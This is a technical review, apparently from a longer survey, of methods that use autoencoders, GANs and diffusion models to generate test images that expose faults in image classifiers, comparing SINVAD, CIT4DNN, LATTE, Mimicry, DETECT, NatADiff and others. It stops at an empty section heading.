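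SINVAD generates images near the classifier's decision boundary. On its digits, the classifier's two highest class scores differed by 0.06 on average, compared with almost 1.00 on ordinary test digits. The average gap was 0.13 compared with 0.92 for clothing, and 0.04 compared with 0.20 for ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

People found SINVAD's digits more ambiguous than those from pixel attacks, so a classifier may be right to give different classes similar scores for many of them. A small gap between scores is therefore not an error in itself, and these images are better for checking where a decision boundary lies than for counting mistakes.

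### Which classes are too easy to confuse?

The search can also target a particular class by making the fitness score infinite whenever the classifier predicts any other class. Kang and colleagues ran this search 1,000 times for each pair of digits and called how often it succeeded the class escape rate. Pairs that look alike, such as 4 and 9, should have high rates with any classifier, so a high rate is more suspicious when the two classes look nothing alike.

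One experiment tested whether the escape rate detects bad training data, using new classifiers trained with some labels deliberately mixed up between dissimilar classes, such as 0 and 1. When at most 10% of the labels were mixed, the rise in the escape rate correlated at 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. At 20% or more, the two measures were about equally good, so the search is most useful when only a small share of the labels are wrong.

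However, Kang and colleagues measured the rise in escape rate against a classifier trained on clean labels. A developer who suspects bad labels usually has no such classifier, and would have to compare an escape rate with those of other pairs or of an earlier version to judge whether it is too high.

### The autoencoder can cause errors by itself

Encoding an image and decoding it again loses some detail, even if the search changes nothing in between. Kang and colleagues measured the effect on a ten-class classifier of small ImageNet photographs. It correctly labelled 67.4% of the original images, 59.5% of those rebuilt by a very deep autoencoder, and 32.6% of those rebuilt by a simple one.

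With the simple autoencoder, a tester could report hundreds of failures without searching at all. Testers can prevent this by decoding each seed unchanged and discarding it if the classifier mislabels the decoded image. A simple autoencoder is good enough for handwritten digits, and Kang and colleagues found that the number of latent dimensions made little difference unless it fell below about ten.

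### CIT4DNN covers combinations of latent ranges

SINVAD starts from a seed and may return many similar images. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, which uses combinatorial testing to spread its tests over the latent space. It uses no seeds and does not look for errors. A conventional program with many settings has too many complete combinations to test, so combinatorial testing uses a much smaller set of tests that includes every combination of any two or three settings.

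Suppose an autoencoder has three latent dimensions, which happen to control a digit's slant, stroke thickness and width. Each follows a standard bell curve, so cutting it at −0.43 and 0.43 gives three ranges, low, middle and high, that each contain a third of the probability. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 complete combinations. Testing only pairs requires nine images:

| Test | Slant | Thickness | Width |
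|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | Middle | Middle |
| 3 | Low | High | High |
| 4 | Middle | Low | Middle |
| 5 | Middle | Middle | High |
| 6 | Middle | High | Low |
| 7 | High | Low | High |
| 8 | High | Middle | Low |
| 9 | High | High | Middle |

Any two columns of the table contain all nine pairs of ranges. Software testers call such a table a covering array. Tests based on this one would miss an error that occurs only when all three values are high, because no row has that combination.

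To turn test 7 into an image, the program draws a random number from each range, for example 0.9, −1.1 and 0.6, and decodes the resulting vector.

The tester can also choose how rare the images should be. A vector's distance from the centre of the latent space indicates how unusual it is. The vector for test 7 is √(0.9² + 1.1² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.54 from the centre, which is ordinary for three dimensions. If the tester asks for vectors outside the central 99% of the distribution but inside the central 99.99%, the distance has to be between about 3.58 and 4.75. A constraint solver then finds a vector at a suitable distance in the same three ranges as test 7, such as (2.25, −2.75, 1.5), which is 3.86 from the centre. A vector with all three values in the middle range can be at most 0.75 from the centre, so the program leaves out combinations like this that cannot reach the required distance. It also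 builds a second array for vectors unusually close to the centre, which are rare too.

Dola and colleagues divide each of the nine latent dimensions of their digit autoencoder into 20 ranges. This gives 512 billion complete combinations and 672,000 combinations of ranges from three dimensions. About 14,700 images cover all 672,000. The covering array that specifies these images doesn't depend on what they show, so testers can reuse it for any dataset whose autoencoder has the same number of dimensions. Swapping the array's columns produces a new set of tests with almost no extra work.

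### More disagreements in rare regions

A CIT4DNN image has neither a seed nor a requested class, and therefore no expected label. Dola and colleagues instead count an image as a failure if two classifiers trained for the same task disagree about it. The table shows the share of images that caused disagreement in the central 99% of the distribution and in a rare region that contains about one latent vector in 10,000:

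| Dataset | Central 99% | Rare region |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |

Classifiers may do worse on unusual images because they saw few of them in training. But the autoencoder also saw few of them, so some of the images it decodes may be malformed. If its latent vectors followed the bell curve exactly, only about six of the 60,000 training digits would fall in the rare region. Dola and colleagues measured the realism of images from the central region only, and they expect images from too far out to stop resembling the training data. The jump from 5.2% to 19.6% therefore suggests a weakness in the classifiers but doesn't prove one until someone checks the rare images by eye.

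CIT4DNN's efficiency is better established. Random sampling took an hour and about 1.5 billion vectors to cover 88% of the three-way combinations in the rare region for digits. CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,100 images in 74 seconds. For ordinary digits, random sampling also reached full coverage but needed about seven times as many images as CIT4DNN.

The images also vary by human standards. Dola and colleagues placed digits from the central and rare regions on the feature maps that DeepHyperion-CS uses. These digits filled more cells than DeepHyperion-CS's own, after less than two minutes of computing compared with an hour for DeepHyperion-CS. The number of filled cells measures only variety, whereas DeepHyperion-CS also looks for errors.

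In a comparison on ordinary digits, SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours, while CIT4DNN found 671 with its first set of tests. CIT4DNN reached 1,339 in 50 seconds after swapping the columns of its array to make a second set.

### LATTE steps towards other classes

Duan and colleagues designed LATTE to explore many directions around each seed without a search. It encodes the seed and an image from another class, called the anchor. It divides the line between their latent codes into ten equal steps, and by default moves three steps from the seed:

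new code = seed code + 0.3 × (anchor code − seed code)

Suppose the seed's code is (2, 0) and the anchor's is (−1, 4). The difference is (−3, 4), so the new code is (2 − 0.9, 0 + 1.2) = (1.1, 1.2).

LATTE then replaces this code with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that the autoencoder learned in training. If the entries are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the decoder receives (1, 1), which is the nearest. After a single step, the code would have been (1.7, 0.4), which is closest to (2, 0), so the image would not have changed.

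LATTE's codebook has 512 entries. Each image is represented by many small codes, each matched to an entry separately, since otherwise the decoder could produce only 512 different images. The codebook therefore ensures that the decoder was trained on each individual code it receives, but not necessarily on their arrangement.

LATTE is fast because it makes one image per pair without waiting for the classifier's output. On ImageNet with the classifier VGG19, it took 54 seconds to generate and test 10,000 images, compared with 68 for SINVAD and 214 for Mimicry, a boundary-testing tool that repeatedly refines its images. These times exclude training the generative models.

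Duan and colleagues tested LATTE on five datasets and ten classifiers. Six of the classifiers were tested individually, starting from 100 seeds that each had labelled correctly. The table gives the reported failures for three of them, with the average semantic drift for the dataset in brackets:

| Dataset and classifier | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 298 (0.135) | 2,314 (0.159) | 2,875 (0.112) |
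| Small colour photographs, VGG16 | 684 (0.124) | 4,287 (0.142) | 5,513 (0.103) |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 942 (0.093) | 5,614 (0.114) | 6,137 (0.066) |

Semantic drift measures how far an image has moved from its seed in the feature space of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained without class labels. A drift of 0 means the two images' features point in the same direction.

LATTE found the most failures and had the least drift in every row. But each tool used its own generative model, so some of the advantage may come from LATTE's autoencoder rather than its anchors. SINVAD's counts are also low partly because it aims to find an image close to the boundary for each seed, rather than as many failures as possible.

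### What are LATTE's counts out of?

Duan and colleagues write that they generated 10,000 images for each of the 100 seeds, which would make a million, but also that the total was 10,000. The 6,137 failures on VGG19 are therefore 61% of the images if the total was 10,000, or 0.6% if it was a million.

A rate of 61% seems more likely. The running times are for 10,000 images, and the count could also be an average per seed, which would give the same percentage. An earlier tool by the same team points the same way. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, presented ARGUS, which also moves a seed's code towards images of other classes. With a move of 30%, its error rates match LATTE's counts digit for digit on four classifiers:

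| Classifier | ARGUS error rate | LATTE failures |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.13% | 5,513 |
| ResNet18 | 48.02% | 4,802 |
| VGG19 | 61.37% | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 | 62.84% | 6,284 |

The LATTE paper does not explain this match, and two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree this exactly four times. The ARGUS experiments used ten seeds, 30,000 altered images per seed and 50 ImageNet classes. The LATTE experiments used 100 seeds and all 1,000 classes, and averaged the results of ten runs.

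The count for LeNet-5 is also inconsistent, at 2,875 in the main comparison but more than 4,300 in a later experiment with the same step size. The exact counts need clarification before anyone relies on them, though these problems do not show that LATTE finds fewer failures than competing methods.

The experiments with pairs of classifiers used 10,000 images per tool. On handwritten digits, LATTE's images caused 2,756 disagreements, CIT4DNN's 718 and SINVAD's 264. LATTE's images also caused the most disagreements on clothing and house numbers, roughly twice as many as CIT4DNN's.

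### Does the label survive the step?

LATTE's single-classifier test counts any change of prediction as a failure, even if the altered image no longer shows the seed's class. This is a real risk because LATTE moves the image towards another class by design.

Duan and colleagues describe a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error, and use low drift as evidence that the images stay close to their seeds. But an image can stay close to its seed and still change its label. A short stroke that closes the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9, and a general-purpose vision network may score that as a minor change. The average drift of 0.112 for digits would be more informative beside the average distance between an ordinary 4 and an ordinary 9. If that distance were 0.5, most of LATTE's digits would probably have kept their labels, but if it were 0.1, the drift score would reveal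 almost nothing about the label.

A minority of images can also change class without much effect on the average, and those may be the images that changed the prediction. In the step-size experiments, failures began to level off after three or four steps while drift kept rising, reaching about 0.29 for digits at five steps. Beyond five steps, the images looked increasingly like the anchor. Three steps is a sensible compromise, but the method doesn't guarantee that images from every seed will keep their class.

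In Duan and colleagues' ARGUS experiments, ten people rated how similar altered digits and small photographs were to the originals. Images made with a 30% move scored above 3 out of 4 on average. The participants did not identify the class each image showed, so their ratings don't show whether the altered images kept their original classes.

LATTE compares the prediction for the altered image with the prediction for the original seed, not for a decoded copy of the seed. Some reported failures may therefore come from detail lost in encoding and decoding, especially on ImageNet. Duan and colleagues report results for one to five steps but not for zero, which would show how many predictions change from encoding and decoding alone.

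Comparing two classifiers removes the need for the seed's label, but ambiguous images are still a problem because two good classifiers may well disagree about a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8. A tester could resolve many of these doubts by showing people a random sample of the failures and asking which class they see.

### What these failures reveal

When a classifier mislabels a generated image that is clear and keeps its original label, the failure shows that the classifier can't handle a plausible variation in style or shape, such as a wider digit or a different cut of coat. Pixel noise and fog do not produce such variations. CIT4DNN's rare images can also expose weaknesses on unusual combinations of features that cause no errors separately.

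The latent dimensions have no names, so finding the cause of a failure takes more work than reading one of DeepHyperion's maps, but the covering array helps. If the classifier fails only on test 7 in the example above, the cause might be high slant with low thickness, high slant with high width, or low thickness with high width. The tester can decode the same vector with a middle value for width. If the classifier still fails, the high width was not necessary for the failure, and the combination of slant and thickness is the most likely cause. A person then has to look at the images to see what those dimensions control.

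The search will miss some weaknesses because the autoencoder, like the classifier, learns from a limited dataset. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face dataset with few people of one ethnicity or gender. An autoencoder trained on it will rarely generate faces from that group, so the search may miss errors on people who were also rare in the classifier's training data.

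## Boundary tests and feature edits with generative adversarial networks

Autoencoders tend to produce blurrier images as their subjects become more complex, so testers working with faces, cars or detailed photographs often use generative adversarial networks instead. In the conventional design, one latent vector enters the generator at its first layer and determines the whole image. A small change to that vector can alter a face's pose, age and lighting at once, so the tester cannot tell which change affected the classifier's output.

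### Separate controls for shape and detail

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN, which separates these controls. It builds an image in stages, from a grid of 4 × 4 positions up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. A small mapping network first turns the random latent vector into a second vector, w. Each layer then computes its own "style" from w and uses it to adjust its feature maps, the grids of numbers that record where a visual feature appears:

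new value = scale × (old value − mean of the map) / standard deviation of the map + shift

The style sets the scale and shift. The next layer standardises its feature maps again, which removes the previous adjustment, so each style mainly affects one stage of image generation.

When Karras and his colleagues copied the coarse styles of one face to another, the second face took on the first one's pose, face shape and glasses. The middle styles transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the fine styles transferred mainly the colours.

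The mapping network also helps untangle features. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. The random latent vectors follow a fixed distribution without gaps, so a conventional generator has to distort the space so that no vector produces a long-haired man. This distortion entangles hair length with gender. The vector w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can undo much of the distortion.

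### How Mimicry finds a boundary test

A boundary test is an image for which the classifier gives two or more classes nearly equal scores. It can lie on either side of the decision boundary, so the predicted label may be right or wrong. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* presents Mimicry, which looks for such images by mixing the styles of two classes.

Suppose a tester wants boundary tests for the digit 5. Mimicry generates a 5 with a StyleGAN and checks that the classifier labels it correctly. If the runner-up class is 6, it also generates a 6 and combines the two w vectors layer by layer:

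mixed layer = κ × layer from the 5 + (1 − κ) × layer from the 6

Each layer has its own weight κ, so a mix might take 90% of its coarse shape from the 5 but only 30% of its finer detail. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise this score:

imbalance = |p(5) − p(6)| / [p(5) + p(6)]

Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 give an imbalance of 0.33, while 0.48 and 0.46 give about 0.02. Dividing by the sum penalises images that the classifier assigns to neither digit. For example, scores of 0.11 and 0.09 are also 0.02 apart, but their imbalance is 0.10. A second objective favours weights unlike those already tried. If another class comes closer than 6 during the search, Mimicry can aim for the boundary with that class instead.

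In experiments on five datasets, Mimicry's images came closer to equal class scores than those of SINVAD or DeepJanus wherever those tools could run, although its lead over SINVAD on handwritten digits was not statistically significant. Mimicry also kept to the intended boundary more reliably. On house numbers, the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two for 1% of Mimicry's images, 23% of SINVAD's and 28% of DeepJanus's. However, Mimicry was slower than SINVAD, taking about 79 seconds for 15,000 rounds on handwritten digits, compared with about three seconds.

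### An undecided classifier can be right

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a real chance of being correct. For example, an ultrasound image may not contain enough information for even an expert to tell whether a patient has cancer. A shape halfway between a 5 and a 6 can reasonably be labeled as either, so a good classifier should give both digits similar scores.

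Ambiguity depends on the image and the task, but each classifier has its own decision boundary. As with DeepJanus's frontier pairs, a boundary that runs through clear digits is misplaced. Adding the misclassified clear digits to the training data should improve the classifier, but adding ambiguous shapes may not.

A boundary test therefore shows where the boundary is, and people have to judge whether it is in the wrong place. When a classifier is undecided about an ordinary image, that usually indicates a problem. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 digits in the 10,000-image MNIST test set on which a classifier was least certain, and judged only 18 to be ambiguous. The rest included unreadable digits and clear ones that the classifier should have recognised.

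Mimicry's images are more likely to be ambiguous because it deliberately mixes classes. Its developers showed ten images per dataset to about 20 people, who selected every class they could recognise:

| Dataset | Original class | Target class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| Clothing | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| House numbers | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| Small colour photographs | 47% | 9% | 80% |
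| ImageNet | 19% | 6% | 71% |

On Mimicry's handwritten digits, people were split almost evenly between the two classes, as was the classifier, so these images are little evidence of a fault. The small colour photographs are stronger evidence, because people recognised the original class five times as often as the target, while the classifier rated the two about equally. DeepJanus's digits show the same kind of mismatch, with people recognising the original class 69% of the time and the target 9%, so they may be better than Mimicry's at exposing misplaced boundaries between digits.

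On ImageNet, people named only classes other than the original and the target in nearly half of their answers. The ten options included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, so some people may have confused the species, but many of the images probably also looked unlike any real animal.

How much an image's ambiguity matters depends on the generator's purpose. Weissl and colleagues penalize a generator for images that raters can't decide on, which makes sense for a tool meant to find errors but is too strict for one meant to map a boundary. Counts of changed predictions, which put LATTE ahead of Mimicry in the comparison by Duan and colleagues, miss boundary images that the classifier still labels correctly.

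### Truncation makes the images clearer but more alike

StyleGAN users often improve image quality by truncation, which pulls each vector w towards the average vector:

new w = average + ψ × (w − average)

If w is (2, −1), the average is (0, 1) and ψ is 0.6, the new vector is (1.2, −0.2). Setting ψ to 1 leaves w unchanged, and lower values produce more typical but less varied images.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how this affects boundary tests. They mixed classes as Mimicry does, but used a binary search to find the smallest mix that changed the prediction. For each setting, they collected 25 such images and had two assessors judge whether each was a valid example of its original class. Images judged valid kept their original label, so they are true failures.

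They also tried two variations. The adaptive version lowers ψ for each seed until the seed passes an automatic quality check, which rescues seeds that the program would otherwise discard. The other version uses no mixing at all and just lowers ψ until the prediction changes. The table gives the number of true failures among the 25 images, followed by the number per 100 seeds:

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Small colour photographs |
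|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11; 2.2 | 23; 5.3 | 13; 4.7 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20; 4.4 | 24; 6.1 | 17; 10.7 |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15; 9.3 | 22; 13.0 | 13; 5.1 |
| Truncation alone | 19; 3.8 | 25; 26.8 | 16; 6.0 |

Moderate truncation produced more true failures per seed on all three datasets but made the images less diverse. At ψ = 0.6, the average perceptual distance between accepted images was 22% lower than without truncation for digits, 31% lower for clothing and 10% lower for photographs. The adaptive version largely avoided this loss, and on digits its images were more diverse than those made without truncation.

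Each setting had only 25 images, so the differences on clothing could easily be chance, though the rise from 11 to 20 on digits is probably real. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude in their abstract that mixing detects more faults than truncation alone, but on clothing, truncation alone found about twice as many true failures per seed as the best mixing method.

Truncation alone may also expose a more worrying kind of error, because it makes an image more typical rather than moving it towards another class. In one example, an unreadable digit became readable at ψ = 0.55, but the classifier then misclassified it.

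### DiffGAN looks for disagreement between two classifiers

*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches the latent space of a conventional generative adversarial network for images that two similarly accurate classifiers label differently. Its genetic algorithm rewards a large distance between the classifiers' output scores, adds a bonus of 1 if their predicted labels differ, and separately rewards images unlike those already found.

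Across eight pairs of classifiers, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements in the same time as DRfuzz, a tool that mutates existing images. Three assessors rated samples from six of the pairs and accepted 80% to 91% of DiffGAN's digits and 71% to 78% of its small photographs. They accepted a smaller share of DRfuzz's images on every one of these pairs. They rejected digits that blended two classes evenly.

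Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the images to train a program that chooses which of the two classifiers to trust on a new image. This program is more useful than another failure count to a developer choosing between models with nearly equal accuracy.

### Feature Perturbations alters early layers

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, change an image while the generator is still building it. Their method, Feature Perturbations, uses BigGAN, an adversarial network that generates ImageNet photographs of a requested class. The method adds small numbers to the outputs of the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers, which control features such as an object's shape and position.

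To turn a "palace" prediction into "castle", the program starts with no changes and follows the classifier's gradients back through the generator until "castle" outscores every other class by a set margin. The changes to the early layers are usually small enough to preserve the label, which human raters confirmed for about 80% of images. The pixels can still change a great deal. Moving a dog across a lawn, for example, alters thousands of pixels, but the image still shows a dog.

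To find out whether the tests could reveal a known fault, Dunn and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on eight irrelevant features. They generated 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and counted by eye how many visibly changed the planted feature. Four of the eight show the range:

| Planted rule | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if the colours are vivid, volcano if they are dull | 94% | 88% |
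| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if it is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if there are none | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if it is on the left | 15% | 16% |

The method often removed leaves from oranges but rarely added them to lemons, probably because BigGAN seldom generates lemons with leaves. It can therefore miss a fault if the generator can't easily produce the feature involved. The high percentages also need a control, because volcano pictures may tend to have duller colours anyway. It would help to know how often the colours fade in tests of a classifier without the planted rule.

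On EfficientNet-B4, a highly accurate classifier with no planted fault, the method found at least 200 failures for every pair of classes. These failures were harder to explain because they did not point to simple rules like the ones above.

Dunn and colleagues also ran the tests made for EfficientNet on two classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks. These classifiers correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the images made by pixel attacks, but only 27% and 24% of those made by Feature Perturbations. If a fifth of the Feature Perturbations images had really changed class, that would explain at most 20 points of the 29-point gap, so classifiers that resist pixel attacks still seem to have other weaknesses. With tests made for another classifier, ResNet50, the gap was only 10 or 11 points, and images that changed class could explain all of it.

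### DETECT changes one feature at a time

Feature Perturbations changes many features together, so a person has to guess which one mattered. DETECT, which Chen and colleagues built for their study of learned shortcuts, changes one StyleGAN control at a time. The styles contain thousands of separate numbers, called channels, and many of them affect a single recognisable feature, such as eyebrow height. For a classifier that detects glasses, DETECT works as follows:

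1. It generates a face and uses gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects the classifier's score.
2. It changes each of the most influential channels separately, in the direction that should lower the score.
3. If the score falls by more than 40%, it shows a vision-language model the original image, the altered one and a map of the differences. The model decides whether the change concerned the glasses.
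4. If it did, the feature is relevant. DETECT then searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the vision-language model relabels the resulting image.
5. If it didn't, DETECT records the feature as spurious, meaning that it influences the classifier but should not.

The score here is the raw output before softmax, and a spurious feature is a sign of misplaced reliance, not always a failure.

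Chen and colleagues compared two glasses detectors that were both more than 99% accurate. They had retrained all of ResNet50, a convolutional network, but only the final layers of SWAG, a transformer. For ResNet50, 329 of the 415 influential changes that recurred across images (79%) concerned the glasses, compared with 55 of 168 (33%) for SWAG. ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's included face width and the strength of the light.

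The paper summarizes its results as the share of influential channels that are relevant, which is 0.65 for ResNet50 and 0.41 for SWAG. These shares are harder to interpret because the paper lists 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels for SWAG but only 60 channels in total, so at least 35 must count as both. Such a channel apparently changes the glasses in some faces and something else in others, which weakens the idea that each channel controls a single feature. The counts of individual changes avoid this problem and support the same conclusion.

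Besides architecture, the two detectors differed in their original training and in how much of each network Chen and colleagues retrained. Either difference could explain the result, so the comparison doesn't show that transformers in general rely more on accidental features.

DETECT also makes smaller changes than Mimicry. A simplified version without the relevance check took 1.3 seconds per glasses test, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry, and its images looked much more like the original faces. Much of the speed comes from using the classifier's gradients, which Mimicry doesn't need. For a car detector, Mimicry got closer to the boundary, perhaps because altering one feature was not enough to make the detector miss a car.

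Retraining ResNet50's last layer on a mixture of original and generated faces raised the model's accuracy on held-out generated faces from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on real faces stayed at 99.7%. As in FuzzInsight's retraining experiment, the held-out images came from the same kinds of edit as the generated training images, so the result doesn't show that the classifier has stopped relying on eyebrows in real photographs.

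### Neighbouring classes and accidental cues

Boundary tests show which classes the classifier places next to each other. As with SINVAD's escape rates, unexpected pairs are the most suspicious. If the search keeps reaching 8 from ordinary 7s, the developer should check the training data for mislabelled or missing examples.

Single-feature edits are better at finding the cause of an error than DeepHyperion's maps, which can't always separate features that tend to occur together. When DETECT changes only the lighting on a face and the score for glasses drops sharply, far fewer explanations are possible. The developer can then photograph the same people under different lights to check whether the classifier reacts to real lighting in the same way.

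## Test generation with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, so a tester can change the result at several stages, whereas StyleGAN turns a latent vector into an image in a single pass. Stable Diffusion and many other diffusion models for photographs remove noise from a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder's decoder then turns into pixels.

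### Where a tester can intervene

The starting noise is the simplest thing to change. With the same prompt and settings, different noise produces a different image, so a program can search over the noise as SINVAD searches over an autoencoder's latent vectors. The noise has to stay close to a standard bell curve, because the model has learned to remove only noise of that kind. *InitNO* (2024), which adjusts the noise to make images match their prompts better, therefore penalises noise that drifts from this distribution.

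Repeated changes to the starting noise can move it far from the noise used in training. In Stable Diffusion, this noise is a vector of 16,384 random numbers, so its length is almost always close to √16,384 = 128. If a search adds random noise with half the original standard deviation four times, the length grows to about 128 × √(1 + 4 × 0.25) ≈ 181, which would practically never occur in training.

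A tester can also alter the partly denoised image between steps. *VENOM* (2025) makes a small change at every step, in the direction that raises the score of a chosen wrong class, and smooths the changes by carrying over part of the previous direction. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes another attack, which optimises the latent image directly and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the picture's structure.

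Guidance strength controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + ω × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If the estimates for one latent number are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.50 with it, a strength ω of 1.4 gives 0.62, and 3.5 gives 1.25. A higher ω keeps the image closer to the prompt but reduces variety and sometimes quality.

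Another option is to change the diffusion model itself. *TRAIL* (2025) updates its weights while generating an adversarial image. HyNeA keeps those weights fixed and trains a small control network alongside them. A tester can also rewrite the prompt, as *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) does to change the colour of a vehicle.

### Guidance towards an error can add invisible noise

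*AdvDiff* (2023) uses the gradient of the classifier under test to guide the diffusion model towards images that the classifier misclassifies. At each denoising step, the prompt steers the image towards one class, such as "burger", while the classifier's gradient steers it towards another, such as "banana".

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) explains why the diffusion model often doesn't turn this pull into a visible, natural change. The diffusion model keeps the image close to natural photographs, while the gradient pulls it toward the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. That image is often only a tiny pixel change away, so the result can be an ordinary generated burger with a faint adversarial pattern on it.

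NatADiff discourages this in two ways. It averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the image, because cropping or rotation usually destroys faint patterns. It also partly guides generation with a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger", to bring in visible features of the wrong class. Generating one image takes about 103 seconds.

Collins and colleagues used ResNet-50's gradients to generate images and tested them on eight other classifiers. When the target class was similar to the true one, NatADiff's images fooled these classifiers 64% of the time on average, compared with 39% for plain guidance. This could mean that the classifiers share a weakness, or that some of the images really do contain an object from the target class.

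The evidence is mixed on whether NatADiff's images resemble real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Collins and colleagues measured the distance between the features of generated images and those of a collection of such photographs, so a lower score means a closer resemblance. With ResNet-50 and randomly chosen wrong classes, NatADiff scored 77 and plain guidance scored 92. Targeting similar classes fooled the other classifiers more often, but NatADiff then scored 96 and plain guidance 93.

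### One genetic algorithm for three kinds of generator

Maryam and colleagues searched over starting noise without gradients. Their benchmark applies the same genetic algorithm, guided by the confidence margin, to a variational autoencoder, a conditional adversarial network and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The five tasks cover handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza.

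To combine two parent vectors, the algorithm cuts both at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then adds random noise, with a step size that controls the noise's strength. The initial step size is the range of latent values seen in 1,000 seeds, divided by 10,000 for the low setting or 1,000 for the high one. The step size doubles after each round without improvement and returns to its initial value after an improvement. For example, if the latent values range from −5 to 5, the high setting starts at 0.01 and reaches 1.28 after seven rounds in a row without improvement.

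The program also keeps every latent value within the range observed during the generator's training, to avoid unrealistic images. Maryam and colleagues found this essential in preliminary experiments. The limit is loose because it applies to each value separately. For example, bounds of −5 and 5 would allow a noise vector in which every value is 2, even though it is twice as long as ordinary noise.

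The autoencoder encodes a labelled test image as its seed, while the other two generators start from random vectors and receive the intended class as a label or a prompt. Some of the differences in their results may therefore come from the seeds or the class information rather than the architecture.

For Stable Diffusion, Maryam and colleagues set the guidance strength to 3.5 for seeds and 1.4 during mutation. They write that this favours varied seeds and reliable labels during mutation, but by their own description of guidance, it should make the seeds less varied and the labels less reliable. The weaker guidance during mutation may have caused some of the diffusion model's images to lose their intended labels.

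Each generator produced 100 seeds per task, and the search continued only from seeds the classifier labelled correctly. The search from each seed stopped at the first misclassification, so a seed could yield at most one reported failure. Two of the 364 human assessors then judged each image, either choosing the class they saw or rejecting the image. An image counted as valid only if both agreed that it belonged to the task, so disagreements lowered a generator's score.

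### From reported to true failures

The table gives the results for the high step size. Each cell lists the reported failures, the valid images among them, and the valid images that also kept their label, which are the true failures.

| Task | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
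| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The search found a misclassified image from all but four of the usable seeds, so the number of reported failures mostly reflects how many usable seeds each generator could supply. It is a poor guide to the number of true failures. On house numbers, for example, the diffusion model had the most reported failures but the fewest true ones.

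The order changes on photographs: the diffusion model found 37 true failures on CIFAR-10, about seven times the adversarial network's five. The paper's text claims a lead of up to 32 times, which its results do not support. For pizza, people accepted all 73 of the diffusion model's images as valid, and 63 still showed a pizza.

Even with photographs, a generated image can be valid without preserving its label. People could recognise an object in 82 of the diffusion model's 87 failures on teddy bears, but only 46 still showed a teddy bear. The adversarial network preserved the label less often, in 23 of 71 failures.

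With the low step size, the diffusion model found the most true failures on all five tasks, although on handwritten digits it found only six to the adversarial network's five. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps damage the images across all the generators. On house numbers, however, the diffusion model's true failures fell from 15 to 4 when the step size rose. A tester should therefore try both settings on a small sample before a long run.

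### Why simple models manage digits but not photographs

A handwritten digit has little fine detail, so it stays readable when an autoencoder slightly blurs its edges. Photographs depend on texture, background and small parts, which a simple autoencoder smooths away. The autoencoder produced 100 teddy bears and 100 pizzas as seeds, and the classifier correctly labelled only 14 of the teddy bears and 25 of the pizzas before the search changed these images.

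The assessors found that nine of the 14 surviving autoencoder images of teddy bears and 15 of the 25 of pizzas had kept their labels. They judged what each image showed but not how realistic it looked.

Stable Diffusion learned from detailed colour images and had to adapt to tiny greyscale digits, which Maryam and colleagues suggest is why it produced fewer usable seeds. The size of its latent vector probably matters too, since it contains 16,384 numbers for an image with only 784 pixels. Random changes to so many numbers can easily distort a digit instead of producing a natural variation.

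### What a true failure costs

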